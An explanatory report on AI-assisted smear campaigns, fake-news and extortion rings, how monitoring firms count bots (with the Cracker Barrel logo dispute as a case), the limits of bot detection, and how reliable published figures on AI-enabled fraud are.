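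Some companies try to damage another company's reputation through the press. In 2011 Facebook admitted that it had hired the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, which urged reporters to write about Google's privacy practices without telling them who its client was. Others publish the attacks themselves. A court in British Columbia ordered Valley Traffic Group, a contractor, to pay C$1.5 million for defaming a competitor, Ansan Traffic Group, on websites and blogs in 2012 and 2013, according to Western Standard.

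None of these cases involved AI, and no regulator or court appears to have found that one company hired an AI-driven campaign against another. Suspicion that this happens is common in China's car industry. In January 2026, AI-written articles set two Chinese car brands, Arcfox and Deepal, against each other. Qiao Xinyu, speaking for Arcfox, denied that the company had ever engaged in malicious attacks, according to Gasgoo's *Proliferation of "Arcfox vs. Deepal" AI Press Releases Prompts Responses*.

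Chinese police have found that some people also publish such articles to make money from clicks. In Shanghai, two suspects named Liang and Guo ran more than 4,000 accounts from five computers and three virtual servers, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). They picked trending subjects and had AI rewrite existing articles into distorted or exaggerated ones, producing more than 100 in five minutes. The targets included Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026).

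The pair earned very little per article. They published about 700,000 articles, which drew 80 million views and made a profit of just over 80,000 yuan, or about $11,000. That is an average of 114 views per article and about one yuan per thousand views. At 100 articles every five minutes, the software could have written all of them in less than 25 days. If a person had spent even ten minutes on each article, the work would have taken nearly 117,000 hours, so a business like this only makes sense with automation.

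A second group, in the city of Yantai, spread rumours about the electric cars of Xiaomi, Huawei and Li Auto. After the three companies complained, police spent four months on the case and reviewed more than 3,000 articles, according to Mothership's *12 people in China arrested for spreading fake news about Xiaomi, Huawei* (2025). They arrested 12 people and closed more than 8,000 accounts. The group had used AI to generate the rumours, and police seized over a million yuan, according to an Internet Info Agency report (2026).

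Some campaigns are run for extortion. A Chinese group used AI to fabricate damaging stories about celebrities and television shows, then sold production companies "protection" that included removing the posts. Police arrested 12 suspects, according to OECD's *AI-Driven Blackmail Ring Uses Fake Content to Extort Chinese Entertainment Industry* (2026). The scheme resembles extortion with fake one-star reviews on Google Maps, but its victims were richer.

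The information on these cases comes mainly from Chinese police and news reports based on their announcements, so it should be read with some caution. Police describe some of the articles as "exaggerated" or "insinuating", which is a looser standard than false, and in many countries such articles would be lawful opinion. The figures for accounts and seized money are easier to trust than the judgement that every article was a smear.

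Contractors who sell influence to clients are also well documented, but mostly in politics. In November 2024 Google removed hundreds of fake news sites run by four Chinese public relations companies, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Google disrupts global pro-PRC influence campaign*. The sites published articles on subjects such as Taiwan and Covid-19. Firms like these could easily work for a corporate client. The team behind the data-centre posts did something close to this, as a private company attacking an industry on a government's behalf.

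### How far did the campaigns spread?

Nimmo proposed the Breakout Scale in 2020, before he joined OpenAI, so that researchers could compare campaigns using evidence anyone can observe. It counts how many platforms and communities a story has reached, and whether it has left social media. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories:

| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| One | The story stays in one community on one platform |
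| Two | It spreads to several platforms or several communities, but not both |
| Three | It spreads to several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" Category One. The data-centre campaign probably belongs in that category too, judging by the posts on X that Linvill found, although its operators worked on several platforms. The other ratings in this table are estimates based on the published accounts.

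| Campaign | Evidence of spread | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre posts, 2026 | Posts on X with almost no engagement | One, possibly Two |
| Rare earths, 2022 | Several platforms, few real readers | Two |
| Delivery hoax, 2026 | Reddit and X, then news reports | Three or Four |
| Whitehaven hoax, 2013 | News reports, then a fall in the share price | Six |

The delivery hoax is hard to categorize because most of the press coverage repeated the story to report the denials. DoorDash was one of the companies the hoax harmed, and its chief executive, Tony Xu, also reposted a screenshot of it to tell his followers that it was not about DoorDash. If that counts as amplification by a prominent person, the hoax reached Category Five.

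The scale can also rate a failed campaign highly if applied too literally. After Mandiant published its findings on Lynas, the US Defense Department announced that it had asked other agencies to help review the matter, according to SMaRT Center (2022). This was a policy response to the exposure of the campaign, not to its claims about pollution. Similarly, X's announcement about the data-centre accounts received 3.2 million views, far more than the accounts themselves ever did.

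The scale measures spread, which is only loosely related to harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works badly for campaigns that don't need a large audience, such as an influence service, since banned by Anthropic, that ran fake personas for paying clients. Similarly, a forged document that persuades one regulator or large customer could damage a company more than a post with 87,000 upvotes, but would score very low on the scale. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone believed what they read.

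### What the company can do

DoorDash responded to the Reddit post within about a day, although the post had not named it. Xu wrote "This is not DoorDash" and said he would fire anyone who tolerated such practices. The company also published an article explaining how DoorDash worked, aimed at customers, journalists and the chatbots that many people now ask for information. Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, its head of corporate affairs, said afterwards that the company would have responded the same way if it had known AI was involved.

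Chatbots can spread a false claim without any campaign behind it, so concern about them is reasonable. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI-written search summary contained a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and that customers then cancelled contracts. The company is seeking more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel.

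A denial from the accused company is weak evidence, and weaker still if the company has been caught before. DoorDash could truthfully say that it had no desperation score, but readers had no way to inspect its software. Newton's report was more convincing because he had no reason to protect Uber and he published the forged paper for others to examine. An accused company does best to give outsiders something they can check, such as pay data or an independent audit, which is much easier if it prepared the material beforehand.

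Answering too early can also be a mistake. If Lynas had issued a statement about every fake account, it would have shown the accusations to people who had never seen them. The Breakout Scale can help a company decide when to respond. A company can usually leave a Category One campaign to the platforms, but a story that has reached several communities needs an answer. Some of the critics may also be real. In 2025, both customers and automated accounts attacked the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel over a new logo, and calling all the critics bots would have insulted the real ones.

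Companies can ask platforms to remove fake accounts. Lynas did so every day, but new posts kept appearing. Lacaze found this frustrating, but said the campaign had no discernible effect on the business, which had just reported a record annual profit of A$541 million. Platforms stop more of these posts when they act on their own information. The data-centre accounts that Linvill traced each made two or three posts before X suspended them. But a ban on inauthentic accounts gives a platform no reason to remove a harsh post by a real person, and a company that asks for its removal risks another news story, this time accusing it of censorship.

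A company's last resort is to sue for defamation. In the United States, it has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about it, was at fault, and caused it harm. A prominent company may also have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The statement must identify the company that sues, so DoorDash and Uber would have struggled to sue over a Reddit post that named neither. Uber would have a better case over the forged badge and paper, which did name it, but the hoaxer sent those privately to reporters, who soon stopped believing them.

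A targeted company can rarely sue the platform instead, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American sites that host other people's posts. The protection doesn't cover a company that helps create the content, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, so AI companies may have less protection than social networks.

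A company has to identify an anonymous poster before it can collect damages. It can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order the site to hand over its records. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set out conditions that many other American courts have since adopted in some form. The company must try to notify the poster, quote the exact statements and produce evidence for each part of its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the poster's right to speak anonymously. The request by Dendrite, a software company, failed because it could not show that the messages had harmed it. Even a successful request may produce only the address of a VPN, a service that hides a user's location, and the Chinese operators in OpenAI's report all used one. If they worked for a government, a judgment against them would be almost impossible to enforce.

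Canadian courts have awarded large sums over online campaigns, but a judgment can leave much unsettled. In 2025, an Ontario court awarded nearly C$2 million to an HIV information charity by default, because the defendant never answered the lawsuit (Camley, 2025, *Ontario Superior Court awards nearly CA$2 million in landmark online defamation case*). In another Ontario case, the court ordered a man to pay C$4.7 million for posts about recruiters, which he continued to deny writing (HRD, *Ontario court hands down $4.7M judgement against internet troll*). A third judge, in a case about thousands of anonymous posts that one woman had made over many years, found defamation law inadequate and recognised a new civil wrong of internet harassment (Blakes, *Beyond Defamation*).

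Companies can also use such lawsuits to punish critics. The Canadian investment firm Catalyst Capital sued its rival West Face Capital, The Wall Street Journal and others. An Ontario judge dismissed the suits, saying that Catalyst had "strategically tried to silence" the defendants, and let West Face's defamation claim against Catalyst go ahead, according to Kiladze's *Ontario judge dismisses Catalyst Capital’s lawsuits*. Ontario and many American states allow early dismissal of suits that mainly punish people for speaking on matters of public interest. A company with a real case against a hoaxer can usually avoid dismissal if it has evidence that the statements were false, which is another reason to collect that evidence before deciding whether to sue.

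## How are fake accounts counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

A company under attack online needs to know how many of its critics are real before it apologises, sues or decides to wait. Monitoring firms sell estimates, usually as a percentage. The platform could make a better estimate from its login records, but outsiders see only what accounts do in public, so they look for accounts that behave more alike than strangers would.

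### Signs of a common operator

Analysts mostly look for accounts that publish the same text, post at the same moments, were created within the same few days or share the same links. For each sign, they have to decide how much similarity counts as suspicious. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) connected accounts that shared hashtags, links, images or reposts, or used similar wording. To set the threshold for images, the researchers sorted 618 random pairs into duplicates, near-duplicates, different images and unknown cases, then checked what share of the pairs matched at each possible threshold really were copies.

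Analysts can easily overrate matching post times as evidence that one operator runs two accounts. Suppose two strangers each post 20 times at random during a 16-hour day, which contains 192 five-minute windows. By chance, both will post in about two of the same windows (20 × 20 / 192 ≈ 2.1), so 18 shared windows would be strong evidence of a common operator. But if the analyst treats any two posts in the same week as simultaneous, every pair of active users will match. Real people also react to the same news at the same time, which raises the overlap.

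*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) compares methods that use time windows from five minutes to seven days. The researchers first excluded users with fewer than 10 shared actions, and counted any coordinated users they had excluded as misses. The data-centre accounts that Darren Linvill traced on X made two or three posts each, so they would probably have fallen below that cut-off.

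Creation dates can be stronger evidence. If 1,000 critics had opened their accounts at random over 15 years, about one would have joined every five or six days, so 40 from a single day would stand out. But a news event that brings many people to a platform at once could produce the same cluster. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) allows for coincidence by comparing the number of reposts, hashtags and links that accounts have in common to the number expected by chance, then combining the evidence from all three.

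None of these signs establishes who runs an account, so *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) labels accounts in its data on how posts spread as coordinated but not as inauthentic. Researchers therefore value the few cases where they do know who runs an account. According to *Attentional DoS* (2026), one team bought retweet bots on the black market to study them, and another used accounts that posted in unison and immediately deleted the posts.

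### When a model writes the posts

Copied text once exposed coordinated campaigns. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found very similar patterns in political campaigns on several continents. It attributes them to workers who don't believe in the cause and so spend little time giving each account its own voice. A language model can now write in a different voice for each account.

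Grimme, Pohl and colleagues reported in *Lost in Transformation* that simple measures of similarity could no longer pick out campaigns written by a language model, though a large volume of simultaneous messages still stood out. *TeleTwin* (2026) mixed artificial campaign channels with up to 195 real Telegram channels. A search for duplicate text identified the campaigns perfectly when the channels copied their posts, but did no better than chance when a model paraphrased them. Timing and shared links remained useful signals in some tests and weakened in others. Rewording the posts doesn't hide the fact that a campaign still has to push one story within a limited time.

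*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in *PLOS ONE* in November, is the most recent attempt to use what remains. Christian Grimme of the University of Münster had GPT write messages and mixed them into streams of real posts. RoBERTa, the older language model that Schäfer and colleagues used on reviews, spotted the AI-written messages best of the detectors he tried. He then grouped its results by time, user and topic to look for small campaigns, and found clear patterns in the ones he had planted.

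Grouping posts helps because one flagged post means little. If a detector flags 80% of AI-written posts and 5% of human ones, 15 flags among an account's 20 posts are almost impossible to explain by chance. But a person who writes stiffly, or who uses a chatbot to correct their English, may trigger the detector every time. Looking at many accounts together reduces this problem, since dozens of such writers are unlikely to take up the same subject in the same hour.

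Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This result is weaker because nobody knows which of those posts belonged to campaigns, and some of the increase may have come from more people using chatbots that year. Detecting AI-generated text may remain possible, since *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* reports that the output of nine open-weight models could still be told apart from human posts. But detection can't establish who organised the posts.

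### Five percentages for one logo

*Cracker Barrel's inconvenient fact* (Durbin, 2025) describes how Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain with a country-store theme, mentioned a new logo in the fourth paragraph of a press release about its autumn menu. The new logo left out the old one's picture of a man in overalls leaning on a barrel. Critics called the change "woke", and some urged a boycott. The company restored the old logo on 26 August 2025, eight days after the press release.

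PeakMetrics and Cyabra, which sell social media monitoring, published counts of the fake accounts involved in the controversy over Cracker Barrel's logo. Cyabra's counts are in *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel’s $100M Logo Crisis*. Consultants hired by Cracker Barrel produced another estimate.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share they judged fake or automated |
|---|---|---|
| PeakMetrics | 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours | 44.5% |
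| PeakMetrics | The posts among them that called for a boycott | 49% |
| PeakMetrics | More than two million posts, 19 August to 5 September | 24% |
| Cyabra | Profiles in the conversation | 21% |
| The company's consultants | Critical activity | 32% to 37% |

Some of the difference arises because Cyabra counted profiles and PeakMetrics counted posts. If 21 of 100 accounts are fake and post three times as often as the real ones, they produce 63 of every 142 posts, or 44%, so 21% of profiles and 44.5% of posts could describe the same crowd. But the two firms seem to have looked at different crowds. Cyabra attributes "hundreds" of posts and comments to its fake profiles, while PeakMetrics flagged about 23,000 posts from a single day.

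The period counted matters as much. PeakMetrics' share of suspect posts fell from 44.5% to 24% when it counted 18 days instead of one, presumably because ordinary people heard about the logo later. At 24%, about 485,000 posts were suspect and more than 1.5 million were not. The consultants counted only critical activity, which leaves out everyone who liked the new logo or joked about it.

The 49% boycott figure represents only about 490 posts. According to Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say*, about 1,000 posts called for a boycott in the first day. PeakMetrics says some accounts repeated the same boycott message 10 to 20 times. If all 490 posts came from accounts like that, fewer than 50 accounts wrote them.

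PeakMetrics also reports that 70% of boycott posts used identical phrasing. If that holds for the first day, about 700 posts shared the same wording, and at least 210 of them came from accounts that PeakMetrics did not flag, probably run by people repeating a slogan. The firm calls the bots "AI-driven", but identical wording is poor evidence of that because bots can copy a sentence without a language model.

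The counts also depend on how likely an account must be to be a bot before it is counted. Gizmodo says PeakMetrics counted posts with a "likely or higher" chance of being automated. PR Daily (2025) described the 44.5% as accounts that "were bots or could be bots", but also reported that research showed about half of the outcry was fake. It lists duplicate messages, constant reposting and posting nearly round the clock as signs of a bot, but an angry customer can show all of these over a weekend.

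The effect of such mistakes is easy to calculate. If a share *p* of posts is really automated, and software catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

flagged share = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

PeakMetrics gives no error rates alongside its figures. Suppose its software catches 80% of automated posts. The true share then depends heavily on *f*:

| Human posts wrongly flagged | True share if 24% of posts are flagged | True share if 44.5% are flagged |
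|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 53% |
| 10% | 20% | 49% |
| 20% | 7% | 41% |

The first-day figure is high enough that a great many early posts were probably automated, even if the detection software is inaccurate. The figure for the whole period might reflect a large network of bots or very few.

An error rate of 20% is plausible. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil found that in April 2018 Botometer, then the best-known academic tool for spotting bots, gave nearly half of the members of the US Congress on Twitter a score that researchers commonly treated as a sign of a bot. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that the usual tests overstate the accuracy of bot detectors because those tests pick users at random. A fairer test would include harmless people who post as often as bots do, and would check the detector on later events and other platforms, where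 detectors often fail.

Detection errors can also affect some groups more than others. *TeleTwin* set each detector to catch 80% of the campaign channels, then checked which ordinary channels it wrongly flagged. Detectors designed for quiet campaigns wrongly flagged some political communities more than others. If the same is true of commercial software, the bot count for a company whose critics lean to one side politically could partly reflect their politics.

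### What did the fake accounts cause?

PeakMetrics found that people started the criticism. Meme and activist accounts with large followings were among the first to call the logo woke, and bots then repeated the complaint. Politicians joined in, and on the morning of 26 August President Trump urged the company to restore the old logo, which it had done by that evening. CommPRO's *Cracker Barrel’s Branding Fumble Fuels Shareholder Revolt* reports that another monitoring firm, Truescope, credited Fox News and Trump with amplifying the criticism. A president's post is enough to put a story in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, regardless of how many other participants are fake.

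Cyabra makes a much stronger claim, that the fake campaign "succeeded" and that a 10.5% fall in the share price, worth about $100 million, is "concrete evidence" of the damage. It argues that the price fell when the fake accounts were most active. But accounts that chase popular subjects are busiest when real people are too, so the timing can't be used to separate their effects. Cyabra's other figures are modest. The fake profiles had 4.45 million potential views, which normally counts people who could have seen a post, not those who did. They drew 3,268 engagements from genuine users, about one for every 1,360 potential views.

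The shares rose 8% to $62.33 the day after the company restored the old logo, above their price before the announcement. PeakMetrics was still counting automated posts nine days later. Investors therefore seem to have cared about whether the company would keep fighting its customers, not about the number of posts.

Sales are better evidence of how customers reacted, because bots don't buy meals. Cracker Barrel's same-store sales had grown for four quarters in a row before the dispute. They then fell 5% in the autumn and 7% in the quarter to the end of January, according to Durbin (2026), in *Cracker Barrel CEO steps down a year after logo debacle*. Some customers were evidently angry, or at least put off, but bots may have helped to bring the logo to their attention.

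To separate the two, an analyst would need to know who saw which posts, and when. X could check how many real users saw a flagged post before they complained. If most had not, the bots were following real users. Fortune (2025) reported that Cracker Barrel's loyalty programme had 9 million members, 300,000 of whom had joined in the four weeks to mid-September, which doesn't look like customers leaving in large numbers. The company could use its records to compare how often regulars visited before and after August, and ask a random sample of them what they thought of the logo and where they had heard about it.

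An experiment would provide stronger evidence, but nobody could ethically run one against a real company. In *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) used their own bots to spread messages on Twitter. A model in which people respond to the number of different sources they hear from fitted the results better than one in which each exposure works independently. Bots could therefore matter even if each has a tiny audience, because five accounts making the same complaint may persuade someone whom one account would not.

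### An experiment that nobody ran

An event that silenced bots but not real users would be nearly as useful, and many people thought one had occurred in October 2026. Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, between 7 and 11 October. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet in communities that support Trump, Germany's AfD party and Britain's Reform UK. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views.

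Graphika, which sells analysis of online networks, tested the claim in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. It found that the most widely cited chart came from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, and measured automated traffic from Yandex's network, not social media accounts. Most of that traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, and it stops whenever Yandex goes offline.

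Graphika then counted posts in the communities themselves. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, down 4% from 42,040 posts by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. Their Sunday total had moved by as much as 38% in the previous 11 weeks. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

The test refutes the claim that the strikes silenced these accounts, but it doesn't prove that the accounts are genuine. Deilmann (2026) points out in *Gekaufte Mehrheit* that many networks spreading disinformation in the Kremlin's interest operate from outside Russia, where the strikes would not have affected them. The accounts averaged about 40 posts each that Sunday, so software that treats heavy posting as suspicious would flag many of them regardless of who runs them.

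### What is the normal level of bots?

Graphika could recognise an ordinary week because it had counts from earlier weeks. Counts of bots in a company's crisis rarely come with such a comparison, but *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) gives one. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Workday and others suffered outages within about a week that November. PeakMetrics estimated that bots wrote roughly 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories about several of them. For Workday, it estimated that bots wrote 34% of the conspiracy posts and 27% of the other posts about the same outage.

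The share of posts suspected of being automated was only seven points higher for the conspiracy theories than for ordinary talk about a software failure. PeakMetrics' figures of 26% for conspiracy theories about Microsoft and 24% for Cracker Barrel over 18 days were both lower than its figure for the ordinary Workday posts. PeakMetrics may have changed its methods between 2025 and 2026, and one outage is weak evidence of a normal level. But the comparison suggests that about a quarter of the posts on almost any busy subject may look automated to this software. Only the first day of the logo dispute was clearly above that level.

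Software also decided which posts about the outages counted as conspiracy theories, which adds another source of error. Buyers of such counts should ask for the software's error rates so that they can correct the totals. *State-sponsored agenda setting*, an academic study of accusations of corruption against Ukraine's president, reports these rates. A language model classified 40,000 posts, and two people checked its work on 299 of them. When the model labelled a post as implying corruption, it was right 87% of the time, but it found only 58% of the posts that did. For every 1,000 posts it flagged, about 870 were correct, and the real total was about 870 / 0.58 = 1,500.

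The operators of the outage accounts are unknown. A PeakMetrics spokesperson told Axios that most of the activity was aimed at "gaming the platforms' algorithms", which suggests the operators wanted attention rather than to harm Microsoft or Workday. A shortage of facts also contributed to the rumours. Speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day, when the outage had lasted more than 12 hours. A company facing a long outage may gain more from explaining the fault than from hunting for bots.

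### Real critics and real recordings

Companies that sell bot detection and the executives who buy it can both benefit from a high count of fake accounts. A high count brings the seller customers and gives an executive an excuse for a decision that has gone badly. Cyabra, which sells bot detection, lists criticism of individual executives and more engagement than usual among its warning signs of a coordinated attack, but any genuine boycott would show both. It also suggests considering a partnership with an "authenticity detection" service. Academic researchers are biased too, because a detector that works is easier to publish than one that fails, but they publish the data needed to check their results more often than sellers do.

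A company that trusts a count of fake accounts may ignore its real customers. Gizmodo suggested that firms like Cracker Barrel might ignore such outrage in future, although it had just noted that about three-quarters of the posts came from people. But in September 2025 Cracker Barrel's chief executive, Julie Masino, told investors that the response was strong because of how much guests saw their own story in the restaurants. The company had also halted its remodelling of the dining rooms, which customers disliked too. Masino announced her departure in July 2026.

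A company can dismiss a genuine recording in the same way, by calling it AI. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend", which grows as people learn more about deepfakes. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it on more than 15,000 American adults, using real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called a story misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly not when it was a video.

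The family of Walter Huang, who died in a 2018 crash while using Tesla's Autopilot, wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details and that, as a famous man, he was the subject of many deepfakes, but they did not show that these recordings were fake. In 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person avoid answering for their public statements, and she tentatively ordered Musk to testify.

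## How large is the problem, and which figures hold up?

Fraud losses are easier to count than bots, because a company that has paid a criminal knows how much it sent. It usually doesn't know whether a model produced the voice or email that fooled it, so official fraud totals are fairly reliable but official figures for AI-enabled fraud are not. Several of the most quoted numbers are even less reliable, and some don't measure AI fraud at all.

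### Which evidence to trust, and for what

Court records are the strongest evidence that a particular scheme happened, because each side can challenge the other's account. Christopher Woolcott's admission that he used ChatGPT is more reliable than any statistic about AI and forgery. But few cases reach court, and those that do rarely establish which software a defendant used. An indictment, such as the one in New York, gives only the prosecution's account, which the defense can challenge at trial.

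Controlled studies, such as those of cloned voices, are about as reliable on the narrower question of whether people and software can recognise fakes, but their volunteers have no money at stake.

Official complaint totals are the best guide to scale, but they leave out victims who are too embarrassed to report and depend on how well those who do report understood the crime. Platforms choose what to publish in their reports, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. Surveys of executives tend to draw responses from people already worried about the subject, and a vague word such as "incident" can cover both a failed scam call and a large loss.

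Estimates from firms that sell protection are the least reliable. The data may be real, but each firm collects them from its own customers, classifies them with its own software, and has its marketing staff choose which percentage to announce. A large percentage rise given without a starting number is a good reason to disregard the estimate.

### What the FBI counts as AI

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims of online crime filed 22,364 complaints related to AI with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported losing $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, so most of the money was lost to schemes like the fake investment clubs that the SEC sued, not to attacks on companies.

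The category closest to executive impersonation is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or a supplier to divert a payment. The FBI also includes scams that use phone calls and virtual meetings. Companies and individuals reported 24,768 cases in 2025 and lost $3.05 billion. Only 135 of those complaints carry the AI label, and they account for $30 million, or about 1% of the losses.

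The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. The count can therefore include a victim who guesses that a caller used a cloned voice, or one who bought a worthless "AI trading bot" from an ordinary swindler. It leaves out victims of AI-enabled fraud who never suspected AI and so didn't mention it.

The New York indictment suggests that much of the money lost to AI-assisted fraud isn't labelled as such. Prosecutors say the gang took $129 million, more than four times the AI-labelled total for business email compromise in 2025. Some victims were outside the United States and some paid in other years, but those payments would have to make up most of the $129 million for the two figures to be consistent.

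The FBI also argues that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Its evidence is that investment fraud cost more than $8 billion in total, while the part labelled as involving AI cost only $632 million. The conclusion may be right, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraud used no AI.

The breakdown by type of crime also accounts for only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-labelled complaints, and $799 million of their $893 million in losses. Even if the missing $94 million all came from business email compromise, AI's share of losses from that crime would be only about 4%.

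The FBI did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to calculate yet. Reported losses from all business email compromise, with or without AI, were about $2.7 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and grew by 11% over the next three years, roughly in line with inflation. Losses from all crimes reported to the centre doubled over the same period. The figures show no surge in business email compromise, though better controls at banks and companies may have offset some of what criminals gained from AI.

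Banks file a separate set of reports with FinCEN. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, FinCEN's analysis found a spike in reports of suspected deepfakes, often forged identity documents. In a 2024 alert, FinCEN asked banks to include a set phrase in these reports, which lets it count them from then on. The alert included no total, and the reports cover suspected deepfakes, not confirmed ones.

### Britain, Hong Kong and Singapore

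Despite the alarm about generative AI, British losses fell in 2025 for the frauds that a convincing artificial voice should help most. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts "CEO scams" separately from fake supplier invoices. UK Finance's members recorded 197 CEO scams in 2025, the fewest since the series began in 2020, and losses fell 53% to £5.6 million. Losses to criminals posing as the police or a bank, who often telephone, fell 18%.

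The count covers only cases in which money was lost, so it would not show a rise in failed attempts. It can also miss large cases. The British technology company in the New York indictment reportedly lost roughly £9 million, more than the British total for 2025, so UK Finance must have counted the loss in another year or category, or not received a report of it.

The tables in UK Finance's report have no category for AI. In the foreword, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, the report's commercial partners, which sell fraud detection, describe criminals using AI to scale up and refine their attacks. Press coverage also linked the report's figures to AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reported that two-thirds of the cases began online, "reflecting scammers using AI", but most of those cases are purchase scams, in which a buyer pays for goods that never arrive.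 An expert quoted by SecurityBrief UK cited the same report as evidence that attacks with cloned voices are growing.

Hong Kong's police have counted deepfake fraud separately since 2023. The Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake* lists three cases up to May 2024, including the loss at Arup. The government published it in reply to a legislator who had cited a study claiming that deepfake scams in the city rose tenfold in the first quarter of 2024. The police received one case that quarter. The government later reported three cases for January to November 2024, including a dating and cryptocurrency scheme that took more than HK$360 million.

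Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake scams among 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026, according to the Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). If complaints mentioning AI were as common per head there as in the United States, the police would have received about 200 in those five months. Criminals are unlikely to have stopped using deepfakes in Hong Kong, so the difference is probably mostly due to how cases are counted. The FBI counts any complaint that mentions AI, while the Hong Kong police appear to require some evidence that a deepfake was used.

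Rare cases can still cause large losses. Hong Kong's largest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025 cost HK$145 million, and the criminals used a deepfake of the victim's acquaintance, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*.

In Singapore, losses to business email compromise rose 193% to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, and cases rose 68% to 262 (Singapore Police Force, *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*). The police mention "digital manipulation" among the methods but don't say how many cases involved it. A rise like this may come from a single victim. In 2024 one commodities company lost S$57.2 million, almost as much as all 262 cases combined (Asia News Network, *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024*). National losses to business email compromise fell significantly in 2025 (Singapore Police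 Force, *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*).

### Where the famous numbers come from

The forecast of $40 billion in AI-enabled fraud by 2027 comes from Deloitte's Center for Financial Services. In 2024, it projected that generative AI could help push American fraud losses to that level from $12.3 billion in 2023. The starting figure is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2023, $12.5 billion, most of which had no known connection with AI. Deloitte's projected growth of 32% a year would give about $37 billion by 2027, not $40 billion.

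Losses reported to the FBI have grown by about 29% a year since 2023, so the total may come near the forecast $40 billion. People would probably then say the forecast came true, but the total would cover fraud in general. Based on the 2025 figures, the part labelled as AI would be under $2 billion.

The claim that deepfakes cost Americans $1.1 billion in 2025 seems to come from Surfshark, which sells privacy software and adds up losses from publicly reported incidents. The total is not absurd, since the FBI's own AI figure is $893 million. But some versions of the claim say the money was taken from corporate accounts, which the FBI's $30 million figure for business email compromise does not support. A total built from news reports also depends on whether reporters used the word "deepfake", and a few large cases can dominate it.

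Nobody counted the 8 million deepfakes of 2025. The British government cited the figure early that year as a projection, up from 500,000 in 2023. The earlier number was an estimate by DeepMedia, which sells detection software, of the deepfake videos and voice clips that people would share on social media. If 500,000 doubles every six months for two years, the result is

500,000 × 2⁴ = 8,000,000

The doubling rate resembles one that Sensity, another detection company, reported for videos several years earlier. The real number may be much higher now that video generators are widely available, but it would include jokes, advertisements and sexual images, so it would be a poor measure of fraud against companies.

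The 680% rise in voice cloning fraud appears to come from Pindrop, which sells voice security to call centres. The figure is based on synthetic voices that Pindrop's software detected in calls to its customers in 2024. Many such callers are trying to get into someone else's bank account, not posing as a chief executive, and a detected call need not lead to a loss. Pindrop also announced that deepfake fraud attempts had risen by more than 1,300%, from an average of one a month to seven a day. That change would be a rise of more than 20,000%, so the percentage and the averages can't describe the same thing.

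The claim that 30% of online reviews are fake predates generative AI. In 2012 Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told The New York Times that about a third of consumer reviews on the internet were fake. This was an expert's judgement that no one could have checked across the whole internet. Originality.ai's figure of 31.5% for holiday reviews depends on the company's own detector, so it is weak confirmation. A 2021 estimate by the security firm CHEQ and an economist at the University of Baltimore, which used the review sites' own figures, was 4%. The share varies so much between sites, and between reviews submitted and reviews still visible, that a single percentage for all of them means little.

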